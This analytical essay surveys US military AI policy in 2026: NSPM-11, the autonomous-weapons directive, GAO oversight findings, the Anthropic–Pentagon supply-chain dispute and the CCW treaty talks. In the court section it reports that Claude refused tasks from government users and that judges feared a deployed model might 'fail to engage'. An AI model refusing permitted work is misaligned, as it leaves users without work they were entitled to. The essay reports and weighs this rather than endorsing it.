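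None of these steps had much to do with AI. The administration set out its AI policy in January 2026, in a strategy memorandum that called for an "AI-first" force. Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. In a speech at SpaceX that month, he said the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", according to WSKG's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. Alignment is how closely a system's behaviour matches what people intend.

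On 5 June 2026 Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It requires testing and reliable, controllable systems, and it holds commanders and agency heads accountable. The civil-liberties group EPIC accused the administration of paying "lip service" to rights in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). That is a little harsh, since the testing requirements are real. But the accountability clause concerns censorship, ideological bias, surveillance and the privacy of American citizens. The memorandum's opening paragraph promises "precise operations that minimize harm to civilians", but the document never mentions the law of war by name.

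NSPM-11 also replaced President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and its related guidance. The framework that accompanied Biden's memorandum had barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless they had tested it rigorously and trained people oversaw it. That was one of the few American rules written for decision-support systems. The new memorandum called for replacement guidance within 90 days but did not restate the rule.

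The memorandum gave Hegseth the same 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. The deadline passed on 3 September. No new text seems to have become public by early December, so outsiders can't tell whether the Pentagon has finished the revision or what it changed. The latest version available is from 2023, whose standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment".

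The two senior reviews, one before formal development and one before fielding, are probably the parts most open to change. The deputy secretary can already waive either for "urgent military need" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, told NOTUS that the update did not worry him much because the military wants reliable weapons. That incentive is strong when a failure would kill American troops, but weaker when a weapon or target list works as designed and kills the wrong foreigners.

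A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". The published directive does not require this. The official either misunderstood the policy or was describing a practice that the department could drop without amending it.

Hegseth wants a separate command for autonomous warfare. His memorandum of 30 September 2026 created Project Agincourt to prepare one by October 2027, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported new internal deadlines on 2 December. Congress has more power over such a command than over a directive. The president can create the command alone, but the Senate would have to confirm its four-star commander, and Hegseth may need a new law to get the budget powers he wants, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare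 Through Project Agincourt*.

### What the inspectors found

In May 2026 the inspector general's office published a review of how the Pentagon was carrying out its 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm. According to Military Times, the review found that the department had lost or reassigned staff, stopped funding a civilian-harm data platform, and let a senior steering committee stop meeting. The office could still publish unwelcome findings after the president had dismissed its head, but this review came out three months after the Minab strike, which planners had prepared without the usual civilian-harm team.

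Federal law requires the Pentagon to run its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, but evidently does not require enough staff for the centre to do its work, so the department could cut most of the staff without closing it. Congress could close that gap by setting a minimum number of staff or by making some of the centre's checks compulsory before a planned campaign.

The GAO's October report, *Artificial Intelligence*, examined AI policy rather than civilian harm. The Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026. The GAO surveyed officials on ten projects, including software for identifying targets, processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions. It asked them about the department's six "Responsible AI" tenets, principles from 2021 that cover areas such as testing and monitoring.

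| Finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Officials whose teams had identified risks in operational use | 6 of 10 |
| Officials who said project requirements were not aligned with the tenets | 4 of 10 |
| Officials who did not know if anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment | 3 of 10 |
| Planned Responsible AI efforts still incomplete in April 2026 | 29 of 64 |
| Posts filled in the Responsible AI office in February 2026 | 3 of 10 |

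A team that looks for risks ought to find some, so the first row is not bad news by itself. The third row is more worrying, because if the people building a system don't know whether anyone will monitor it in use, it is hard to see how the department would learn that the system's error rate had risen.

The GAO's sample of ten projects is too small to show much about the others. The GAO did not choose the projects at random, and even if it had, three out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and most teams had taken at least first steps towards the tenets. The staffing figure and the count of unfinished work are firmer because they cover the whole programme.

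A council meant to share solutions between parts of the Pentagon did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told the GAO that the staff had been too busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). Four parts of the department said more collaboration could have helped with problems they had during those months.

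The GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the empty posts. The Pentagon agreed but had done neither by 22 October, and its officials had already told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told WSKG that the tenets come from a memo and are not binding department instructions.

### What Congress has required and asked

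Congress requires the Pentagon to report to it on Directive 3000.09. Under Section 251 of the defence act for fiscal year 2024, the defence secretary must notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days. If the Pentagon has revised it, the committees should learn of the changes even though the public has seen no new text. Section 1061 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, requires the defence secretary to notify the committees of any waiver within 30 days and to describe the weapon, the reason and the expected duration. It also adds legal reviews to the reports that Congress already receives on approvals of lethal autonomous weapons.

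Congress gets a waiver notice only when the Pentagon waives a review that the directive requires. If the Pentagon waived the senior review for three weapons a year, Congress would get three notices a year. If a revised directive exempted that whole class of weapons, Congress would get one notice of the change and no more waiver notices, though the same weapons would still enter service without the review. Both laws also follow the directive in leaving out decision-support software, so the Pentagon could completely change how Maven proposes targets without notifying Congress under either law.

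The Senate's draft of the next defence act goes further. It would forbid the military to use AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", to decide on using nuclear weapons, or to track people in the United States for constitutionally protected activity. It would also require reports on incidents with autonomous weapons and details of safety testing. The ban on planning attacks without human judgment matters most for targeting because it would cover decision support. But the draft doesn't define the judgment it requires, so a commander who approves 1,000 targets in a day could claim to have exercised it.

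The House committee's version would mainly have the Pentagon update its directive while considering many of the same issues, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. In October, the contents of the final act were still unclear. Much of the Senate text supports wider use of AI, so it seems to treat limits and adoption as compatible.

Individual members of Congress mostly ask questions. A week after NSPM-11, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona and a Marine veteran, sent Hegseth six, including how a new directive would deal with recommendations from decision-support systems and who was responsible for limiting civilian harm. Much of his letter concerned American troops killed by friendly fire and allies withdrawing the use of their bases, perhaps because those arguments are more persuasive to a Pentagon that wants speed.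 DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* describes the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the current directive.

A single senator can't compel an answer, but a committee majority can, by subpoena or by holding up funding. The president's party controls both chambers, so Democrats, who have applied most of the pressure over Minab, cannot issue a subpoena on their own.

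Two proposals at September's congressional hearing on military AI would give Congress routine information, so it would not have to ask after each disaster. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA suggested that the Pentagon's legally required annual reports on civilian casualties should state whether AI played a part in each incident. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, wanted the Pentagon to check after operations whether AI-assisted systems had identified their targets correctly. Feldstein's proposal would reveal more, because an error rate would at least allow a comparison with older methods, whereas a count of incidents involving AI would mean little if AI played a part in every strike.

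For now, most of what the public knows has come from journalists and whistleblowers, as Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch told the hearing. In October 2025 most major news organisations gave up their Pentagon press passes rather than accept new restrictions on reporting. The best accounts of the Minab strike appeared after that, so the restrictions have not stopped the leaks. But leaks tend to follow disasters that anger people inside the system, and an unremarkable error that kills one family is much less likely to lead to a leak.

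### Anthropic against the Pentagon

In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's special terms for the military allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon asked the company to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on those two uses.

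Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned as the maker of Claude that it was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the consequences of a mistake. His argument on surveillance was a political opinion, that AI made things possible that existing law had not been written to address.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026, called Claude's abilities "exquisite" and the concerns "understandable", and said that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law for mobilising industry, to compel it to supply Claude. Anthropic refused. On the 27th, the day before the Iran war began, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Formal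 designations under two laws followed in early March.

Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism, and that the law in question covers sabotage by adversaries. She noted that officials had kept negotiating after the designation and had told the company "we are very close here", which seems inconsistent with regarding it as a saboteur.

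On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Claude had refused tasks from government users and that the department could reasonably fear a critical defence system might "fail to engage" (MeriTalk, *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the two rulings are consistent because the first law requires a bad motive and the second does not. "Department of War" is the administration's name for the Defense Department.

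The courts also described the facts differently. Lin found that the limits on military use existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's questions to Claude, alter an installed model or shut it down. The refusals in the record occurred at the CDC, a public health agency using the ordinary commercial version. The appeals judges relied on Anthropic's ability to build its limits into a model through training. Their worry makes some sense for a future model, which the company could train to refuse more, but less for one the Pentagon has already tested and installed.

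For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the order against all business with Anthropic (Military Times, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the petition still pending, Morse predicted that the full court would grant it because it had reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

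### Whether a supplier should set limits

The argument for Anthropic begins with a gap in the law. The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a directive that the defence secretary can rewrite without a vote, so a company that refuses to supply such weapons overrules no law. The company also knows how its own models fail, much as an aircraft maker knows the speed at which a wing breaks, and buyers normally accept such limits without accusing the manufacturer of taking over military decisions.

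The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, wrote that under the majority's reading, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands or risk being "designated a national security threat". Anthropic made the same point in its petition (Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

The argument for the government is that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that accountable officials should make decisions about war, and that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. For example, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to its limits.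 If that is accurate, no armed force could reasonably accept that requirement. The judge in California found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

Private suppliers could also set limits that supporters of Anthropic's two restrictions would oppose. One might refuse to let its software warn about schools because the false alarms annoy its customers, and another might cut off an ally for commercial reasons. The public would have no say in either decision.

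Both sides exaggerate how much power Anthropic had. The company could not stop a strike, and its restrictions did not cover decision support. Hegseth was right that other suppliers would take the work, and Maven moved to their models. One firm's limits would work as a check only if all the leading suppliers adopted them or Congress made them law.

The dispute has been more useful as a source of information, because the lawsuit put the "any lawful use" clause, the emails and the Pentagon's testing arrangements before a judge and the public in more detail than most congressional hearings have. This is a good reason to distinguish between declining to buy from a company and trying to ruin it. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its vendors, but fewer vendors will publicly explain why they refused its terms if it may also punish them for doing so.

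NSPM-11 narrows the suppliers' role further. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system, prevent its use or materially change it without the government's approval. They must also end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against the policy. Exceptions can last up to a year, and agency heads report them to two presidential assistants, not to Congress. The first requirement is sensible, because a billing dispute should not stop software from working during an air raid. It reflects the government's dependence on its suppliers. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, a former senior NSA official describes the government as a large customer of a technology it did not design and cannot replicate.

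Suppliers are also gaining influence as advisers. In September 2026, Hegseth commissioned an advisory panel, Project Meridian, to recommend future military technology. Its co-leaders include Elon Musk, whose Grok model Maven has used, and Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons maker Anduril. Three watchdog groups sued over its closed meetings, and on 23 November a judge called the panel "entirely opaque" and ordered the Pentagon to preserve its records, according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). The administration has invited these founders to advise on military technology while objecting to another company's limits on how the military uses its product.

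### Britain and Israel

Britain has had no public campaign against rules of engagement. *Proceed with Caution*, a 2023 House of Lords committee report on AI in weapons, found that the government had not lived up to its promise to be "ambitious, safe and responsible". The committee also asked for an official definition of autonomous weapons, which ministers declined to adopt. The defence ministry published a detailed policy on dependable AI in 2024.

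Yet British oversight of strikes is limited. Ministers may order attacks without a parliamentary vote, as they did against the Houthis in January 2024, and the Ministry of Defence does not publish its legal reviews of weapons. It has acknowledged one civilian death from the thousands of bombs and missiles used in the air campaign against Islamic State, a figure that independent monitors find very hard to believe. This secrecy long predates AI targeting and has continued under governments of both main parties.

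Israel's courts have stronger formal powers of oversight. The 2006 Supreme Court ruling on targeted killings required an independent investigation after each such attack. No one has shown that such investigations followed the thousands of strikes on junior militants in Gaza. Journalists also have to submit security stories to a military censor, which by +972 Magazine's count blocked 1,635 articles in 2024 and cut parts of 6,265 more. The magazine still published its accounts of Lavender.

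Israel also offers a case in which a supplier did withdraw some services. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft said it did not look at customers' content, so it reviewed its own business records, found evidence that supported parts of the report, and in September disabled some of the unit's services. Microsoft had relied on the press to learn what its customer was doing, and by the time it acted, the unit had reportedly begun moving the data elsewhere.

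The same outlets later reported that Israel's 2021 cloud contract with Google and Amazon bars the companies from suspending Israel's access, even if Israel breaks their terms of service. If so, Israel had already secured by contract what NSPM-11 now demands for the United States. Secrecy and distrust of suppliers therefore extend well beyond the Trump administration. It is harder to find governments in the other two countries openly dismantling offices that their predecessors built, partly because those countries had fewer such offices.

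### Software or politics

The order of events in the United States suggests that the weakening of restraint began with political decisions rather than with AI. During 2025, before it published its AI strategy, the administration dismissed the inspector general and the military lawyers, cut civilian protection and attacked the rules of engagement. None of these actions required new software or resulted from it. The rise in civilian deaths in Yemen that spring also followed a change of leadership, and the military was already using Maven before that change.

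Oversight of AI was already weak before Trump returned. The Responsible AI council stopped meeting in late 2024, under Biden, and the officials responsible blamed a workload that included writing rules for generative AI. The technology was moving too fast for the few people assigned to supervise it. Even a government that fully supported limits would have struggled to oversee 378 projects with three staff, though it would probably have hired more people.

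AI also gave the administration a reason to cut oversight. Hegseth could tell Congress that the United States is in a race to adopt military AI and that committees slow it down, which is much easier to defend than saying that reviews are a waste of time because enemies deserve none. The race argument is partly true, since China won't wait for American committees. It justifies reviewing software faster, with more testers and better tools. It doesn't justify ending the department's tracking of civilian casualties, because that tracking would not slow the adoption of any AI system.

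A future administration could restore the staff, committees and strict rules of engagement within a year or two. But outsiders would still be unable to see targeting records, models would still change between audits, and notification laws would still not cover the software that proposes targets. Those problems need legislation, which should pass before the next campaign because judges are reluctant to intervene during one, as the D.C. Circuit has already shown. When it refused in April to suspend the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, its judges weighed the company's losses against "judicial management of how, and through whom" the department obtains AI in wartime, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*.

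## Rules between states

A national limit on military AI binds only one country's forces, and opponents of the limit can always point to an enemy that has none. A treaty could bind many countries. Governments have discussed one for autonomous weapons since 2014. They broadly accept that international humanitarian law already applies to these weapons, but they disagree about whether that is enough.

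### Whether existing law is enough

The United States, Russia and Israel think existing international humanitarian law (IHL) is enough to govern AI in targeting. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) explains the American reasoning. IHL governs people's decisions, so it covers any weapon, including future ones. Commanders must already distinguish military targets from civilians, weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and take precautions, and they remain answerable whatever the machine does. A treaty would have to define how much human involvement is enough, and no single answer fits every weapon. An air-defense battery may have seconds to fire at a drone, while a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target, may have much longer over a city. A single threshold would either make the battery unusable or excuse carelessness over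 the city.

In most attacks, somebody picks the object that the weapon will hit, but someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. The case for new rules starts from this uncertainty. The user still has to foresee and limit the effects of the attack, but the general rules don't specify how.

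An ICRC working paper (2026) proposes specific rules to fill that gap. Besides the ban it already sought on autonomous weapons that target people, the ICRC wants all other autonomous weapons restricted to targets that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks and warships. That would exclude a school that soldiers use as a barracks, because it is a military objective only through that use, and the soldiers may have left before the weapon arrives.

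Such detailed rules have a precedent in landmines. The ban on indiscriminate attacks already applied to them when states agreed on rules for recording minefields, which gave engineers instructions they could follow. UN secretary-general António Guterres makes a moral argument that doesn't depend on IHL, calling machines that can take lives without human control "politically unacceptable, morally repugnant", according to Fox News' *UN revisits 'killer robot' regulations as concerns about AI-controlled weapons grow*. ICRC's *Preserving human control over the use of force* (2025) argues for acting soon, because limits are easier to agree on before armies depend on the weapons.

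The American objection is strong against a fixed threshold, but the ICRC isn't asking for one. At the September talks its delegate agreed that IHL doesn't always require direct control over the weapon, only over its effects, and pointed out that the proposed limits on area and duration contain no maximum figures. The Lieber Institute article concedes a weakness in the flexible American standard, arguing that oversight in Gaza became nominal once the software produced more targets than people could examine.

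### A veto for every country

The talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines, incendiaries and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a proposal.

In 2021 a majority wanted to open negotiations. According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021), Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for preventing them. The United States proposed spending two years considering a voluntary code of conduct, but the proposal received little support. In September 2025, 39 parties, including France, Germany and Italy, joined Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) in saying they were ready to negotiate. A year later 76 states supported negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks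 on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Seventy of them were parties to the convention, about 55 percent of all parties, which would have been enough to win a majority vote.

Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* explains that many major military states want to keep the subject in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) because its consensus rule protects what they regard as their national security. The rule also means that any agreement has the consent of the states that build the weapons.

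### The experts' text of September 2026

A group of government experts held 30 days of formal meetings over three years on the "elements of an instrument". It adopted a non-binding report in the early hours of 5 September 2026. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a meeting the following week, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, says the report contains an agreed description of lethal autonomous weapons, an affirmation that IHL applies, prohibitions and restrictions that follow from it, a requirement for control and human judgment, and measures on risk and accountability.

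The group reached consensus partly by deleting text. On 3 September the chair removed a paragraph containing the word "shall", which some delegations would not accept because it sounded like a treaty. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the removal, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), which is also an automatic transcript. The American delegate said that day that the overall approach was sound and the remaining problems were technical points of law.

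Human Rights Watch reports that further cuts on the last day, demanded by states including Russia and the United States, removed references to design and development, to ethics, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The ICRC (2026) had argued in August that the last four helped to put the ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice. The chair said the final measures still require that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects. That is a weaker test, because an army could meet it while knowing that its weapon misidentifies one target in five.

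The consensus also hid how little some governments thought they were agreeing to. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said shortly before the adoption that the word "must" in the text only reflected duties each state already had, that the text was not evidence of customary law, and that it should not lead to a treaty.

### "Control and human judgment"

The longest argument was about the human role. Earlier drafts used the phrase "human judgment and control", which the chair proposed changing to "control and human judgment". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records the debate. Israel welcomed the change because the old phrase could suggest that somebody must supervise the weapon continuously. Pakistan objected that "human" now described only the judgment, so a reader might think that a machine could control itself. Britain accepted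 the new wording because armed forces control weapons partly through testing, orders and rules, as well as through an operator.

The more important disagreement was about what a person must be able to do after launch. For example, a commander might send an autonomous drone to hunt radars in a valley for six hours, and after two hours, families fleeing the fighting might set up camp beside one of the radars.

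| Proposed wording | What it would require in the valley |
|---|---|
| Chair's draft: control may be direct or indirect, provided people determine that the expected effects comply with IHL | A determination, which Norway feared could end at launch |
| Irish proposal with Norway's additions: people must also keep the ability to act on their judgment, including when circumstances change | Some means of stopping or redirecting the drone |
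| Israeli proposal: control may be direct or indirect, provided the use complies with IHL | Lawful use, but no particular human decision |

Singapore thought the Irish wording was unworkable for air defence, where no one could intervene in the seconds available. Norway replied that the wording did not require constant control, only that somebody be able to apply a new judgment to the weapon if the law demands one. Norway's reading seems better, because the duty of constant care in Additional Protocol I doesn't end when a commander launches a drone. For missile defence, the crew would normally make the judgment when it switches the battery on.

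In March the United States had suggested "good faith human judgement and care". By September it was willing to accept that people give effect to their judgments through direct or indirect control, including measures taken before use. Pakistan welcomed the change but identified a remaining disagreement over whether to require care, meaning how a commander behaves, or capacity, meaning what the commander is able to do. If care is enough, a diligent commander has complied even if nobody could have stopped the drone.

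The delegates also argued about limits on the number of attacks a weapon may make on its own. Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC wanted the text to mention such limits. Norway called them a practical way to keep the results in line with the commander's intent, because the weapon would need new authorisation after a set number of attacks. Israel wanted the whole list of measures to be optional.

By the last day, the phrase was "control and human judgment". According to an opinion column reposted by the Argentine site Formosa Deportiva, American and Russian lawyers weakened a requirement for people to review targets developed by AI. This overstates the drafts, since even the Irish proposal did not require anyone to review each target.

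### Two more years

The convention's Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November 2026 and ended early on Saturday 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on a binding instrument. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press, which drew on Reuters.

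Some delegations would not accept the verb "negotiate", so as a compromise the experts will "develop" an instrument, as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives the verb as "elaborate". The experts have until 2028 and will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. Activists blamed Russia for most of the obstruction that week.

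Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said the way to a binding instrument was still open, according to Anews. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity. Nakamitsu has a point, because the new mandate calls for an instrument rather than elements of one, as the previous mandate did. But the consensus rule still applies, so any government that opposed a treaty this year can oppose it again in 2028.

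States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations, and the Assembly decides by vote. Countries made the treaties banning anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions outside the CCW in much the same circumstances. Le Poidevin of Reuters reported that In den Bosch warned in March that some countries might do so again.

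### Why decision support falls outside

Almost none of this rule-making covers the software used to choose targets in Gaza and Iran. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the expert group, GGE on LAWS, gives a working description of a lethal autonomous weapons system as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. Maven identifies and ranks targets, but a person approves them and a separate weapon attacks.

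On the last day of the September talks, the chair recorded how the group understood its description. Whether a system fits it depends on what the system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. The description excludes attacks on a specific target, or group of targets, that the personnel planning or carrying out the attack have chosen themselves. It includes systems that work from a category, such as "enemy tanks", and decide which objects belong to it.

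On this reading, the Minab strike falls outside the scope of the talks, because staff approved the building and the missiles flew to its coordinates. The strikes on men whom Lavender flagged also fall outside it, because officers approved each name, even if they took 20 seconds. If an army connected the same software directly to armed drones, the talks would probably cover the combination. A perfunctory approval is therefore enough to keep a targeting system out of any rules the talks produce.

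The Russian drone strike of 6 July 2026 on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, which killed three civilians, is a borderline case. According to Outlook India (2026), a New York Times investigation found that operators directed the drone towards the station and its software then picked the exact target, apparently the propane tanks. Investigators recovered an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that can run image recognition, from the wreckage. The evidence comes from Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and forensic examiners, and Russia has not confirmed it.

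Whether this was an autonomous attack depends on what the operators decided. If they chose the station and the software only chose where to hit it, the drone resembles older missiles that steer themselves in the last seconds. If they sent the drone to an area and it attacked the first thing that looked like a fuel tank, the machine selected the target. The chair's emphasis on capability favours covering the drone in both cases, but the exception for targets that personnel chose favours excluding it in the first.

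Existing law deals with much of this case. A petrol station is a civilian object unless it contributes to military action, and the operators sent a drone to one. They must justify that choice whichever tank the software selected, which supports the American view that the law's obligations fall on people. But Russia could argue that the station supplied the army, and an outsider would struggle to disprove it. The ICRC's proposal would make that argument irrelevant, because autonomous weapons could lawfully attack only objects that are military by nature, and a petrol station is not. This simpler rule would be easier to enforce, though investigators would still need wreckage to show that the weapon was autonomous.

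### Declarations, summits and a second UN process

Governments have dealt with AI decision support mostly through non-binding commitments, such as the US-led political declaration on military AI. Just Security reports that the United States has suspended its work on the declaration. The nearly 60 endorsing states can still follow its text.

The Netherlands started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), partly to widen the discussion beyond autonomous weapons. The first was in The Hague in February 2023. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a "blueprint for action", but China declined. At the third, in A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the declaration. The drop may reflect more demanding wording as well as less interest. Neither the United States nor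 China, the largest military users of AI, signed. Kenya will host a fourth summit in April 2027.

The UN General Assembly also has a process on military AI in general. *Human Rights in the Shadow of Military Exceptionalism* (Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta, 2026) traces it to a 2024 resolution asking for a report. A second resolution led to a three-day meeting in Geneva in June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that the meeting covered Maven and other decision-support tools directly. Participants discussed options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to information exchanges, but agreed only that they should talk again.

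The United States had voted against the second resolution and did not attend, having called UN decisions about AI a violation of national sovereignty. Russia also voted against it, but attended and opposed binding measures. China voted for the resolution. Many states wanted a new working group open to every UN member. Just Security suggests that a consensus rule might persuade the United States and Russia to take part, though it would give them the veto they already have in the CCW.

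### The argument that rivals will not hold back

The American objection is that rivals will automate without limits, that limits reduce military power, and that this loss of power could decide a war, so a democracy should not accept limits that its rivals will not observe.

Rival states may well not restrain their own use of AI in targeting. Russia opposes binding rules and may already be using drones that choose targets. China says that weapons must remain under human control and supports negotiations, but Just Security expects it to be cautious about anything that constrains its forces. The difficulty of verification makes the worry more serious. Inspectors can count missile silos, but they cannot see whether a software update has made a piloted drone autonomous, so a government that kept its promise might be the only one to do so.

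However, the United States helps make its own premise true, because it has opposed the negotiations that might limit Russia and China. At A Coruña the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments face a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each side does better by refusing restraint, though both would do better if both accepted it. The usual solution is an agreement with a way to check compliance, but nobody has worked seriously on how to check it.

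Some limits on military AI would weaken armed forces more than others. A rule that required constant human supervision of missile defences could lead to a ship being sunk. The ICRC's proposal to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature would still let them attack tanks, radars and missile launchers, the targets for which speed matters most. Its proposed ban on using them against people would be a greater disadvantage, particularly for an outnumbered army like Ukraine's, whose drones lose contact with their pilots when the enemy jams the signal. Limits on decision-support systems often only slow targeting. In the example given earlier, ten analysts could check a thousand fixed targets in a little over four days.

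Such costs seldom decide a war that a powerful state has chosen to start. In Iran, even the fast pace of the first day has not ended the conflict. The premise is far more plausible for a small country that fears invasion. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia, which never joined it.

Those departures also show the limits of the reciprocity argument. The governments followed the treaty's own withdrawal procedure, and the treaty covered a type of weapon. The duty to verify a target still applies when the enemy ignores it. Reciprocity can therefore justify refusing or leaving a weapons treaty, but it can't justify bombing a building based on a label from 2013.

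### Whether lawful conduct pays

War on the Rocks answers the same argument by claiming that a lawful strike may still put an army at a disadvantage if it splits a coalition or leads local people to stop giving the army information it needs.

The evidence on information is better than the evidence on alliances, though none of it concerns AI. Andrew Shaver and Jacob Shapiro found in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing* (2021) that Iraqis gave coalition forces fewer tips after those forces killed civilians and more after insurgents did. But Jason Lyall found in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (2009) that insurgent attacks in Chechnya fell by about a quarter in villages that Russian artillery had shelled, compared with similar villages that it had not. Indiscriminate violence sometimes reduces attacks, at least for a while and for an army that doesn't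 depend on the people it shells.

An air campaign like the one in Iran depends less on tips from residents, because it uses satellites and intercepted messages, and more on bases. According to Senator Gallego, some allies had withdrawn access to theirs. They may have done so for other reasons, including opposition to the war itself, so this is weak evidence that careful targeting keeps allies. It does suggest that a government planning a long air war should consider that losing its allies' approval could mean losing access to their bases.

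### When a sponsor stops sponsoring

The United States helped write the eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons that the expert group adopted in 2019, proposed the code of conduct in 2021, and then led the political declaration. It has since moved from promoting voluntary rules to avoiding most international talks on military AI, although it still takes part in the CCW.

The United States refuses a new rule, but its position arguably confirms existing law under the test the International Court of Justice used in *Nicaragua*, because its delegates insist that international humanitarian law already requires human judgment about distinction, proportionality and precautions. Critics can hold the United States to that statement after a strike in which nobody exercised such judgment.

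The effect on new rules is worse. Treaties bind only the states that join, and customary law depends on practice that states accept as legally required. In the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases of 1969, the same court held that this must include the practice of states whose interests the rule specially affects. These would most obviously be the states that build and use autonomous weapons, so 163 votes in New York cannot create customary law over their objections. In its September statement, Türkiye carefully tried to prevent even an agreed text from counting towards it.

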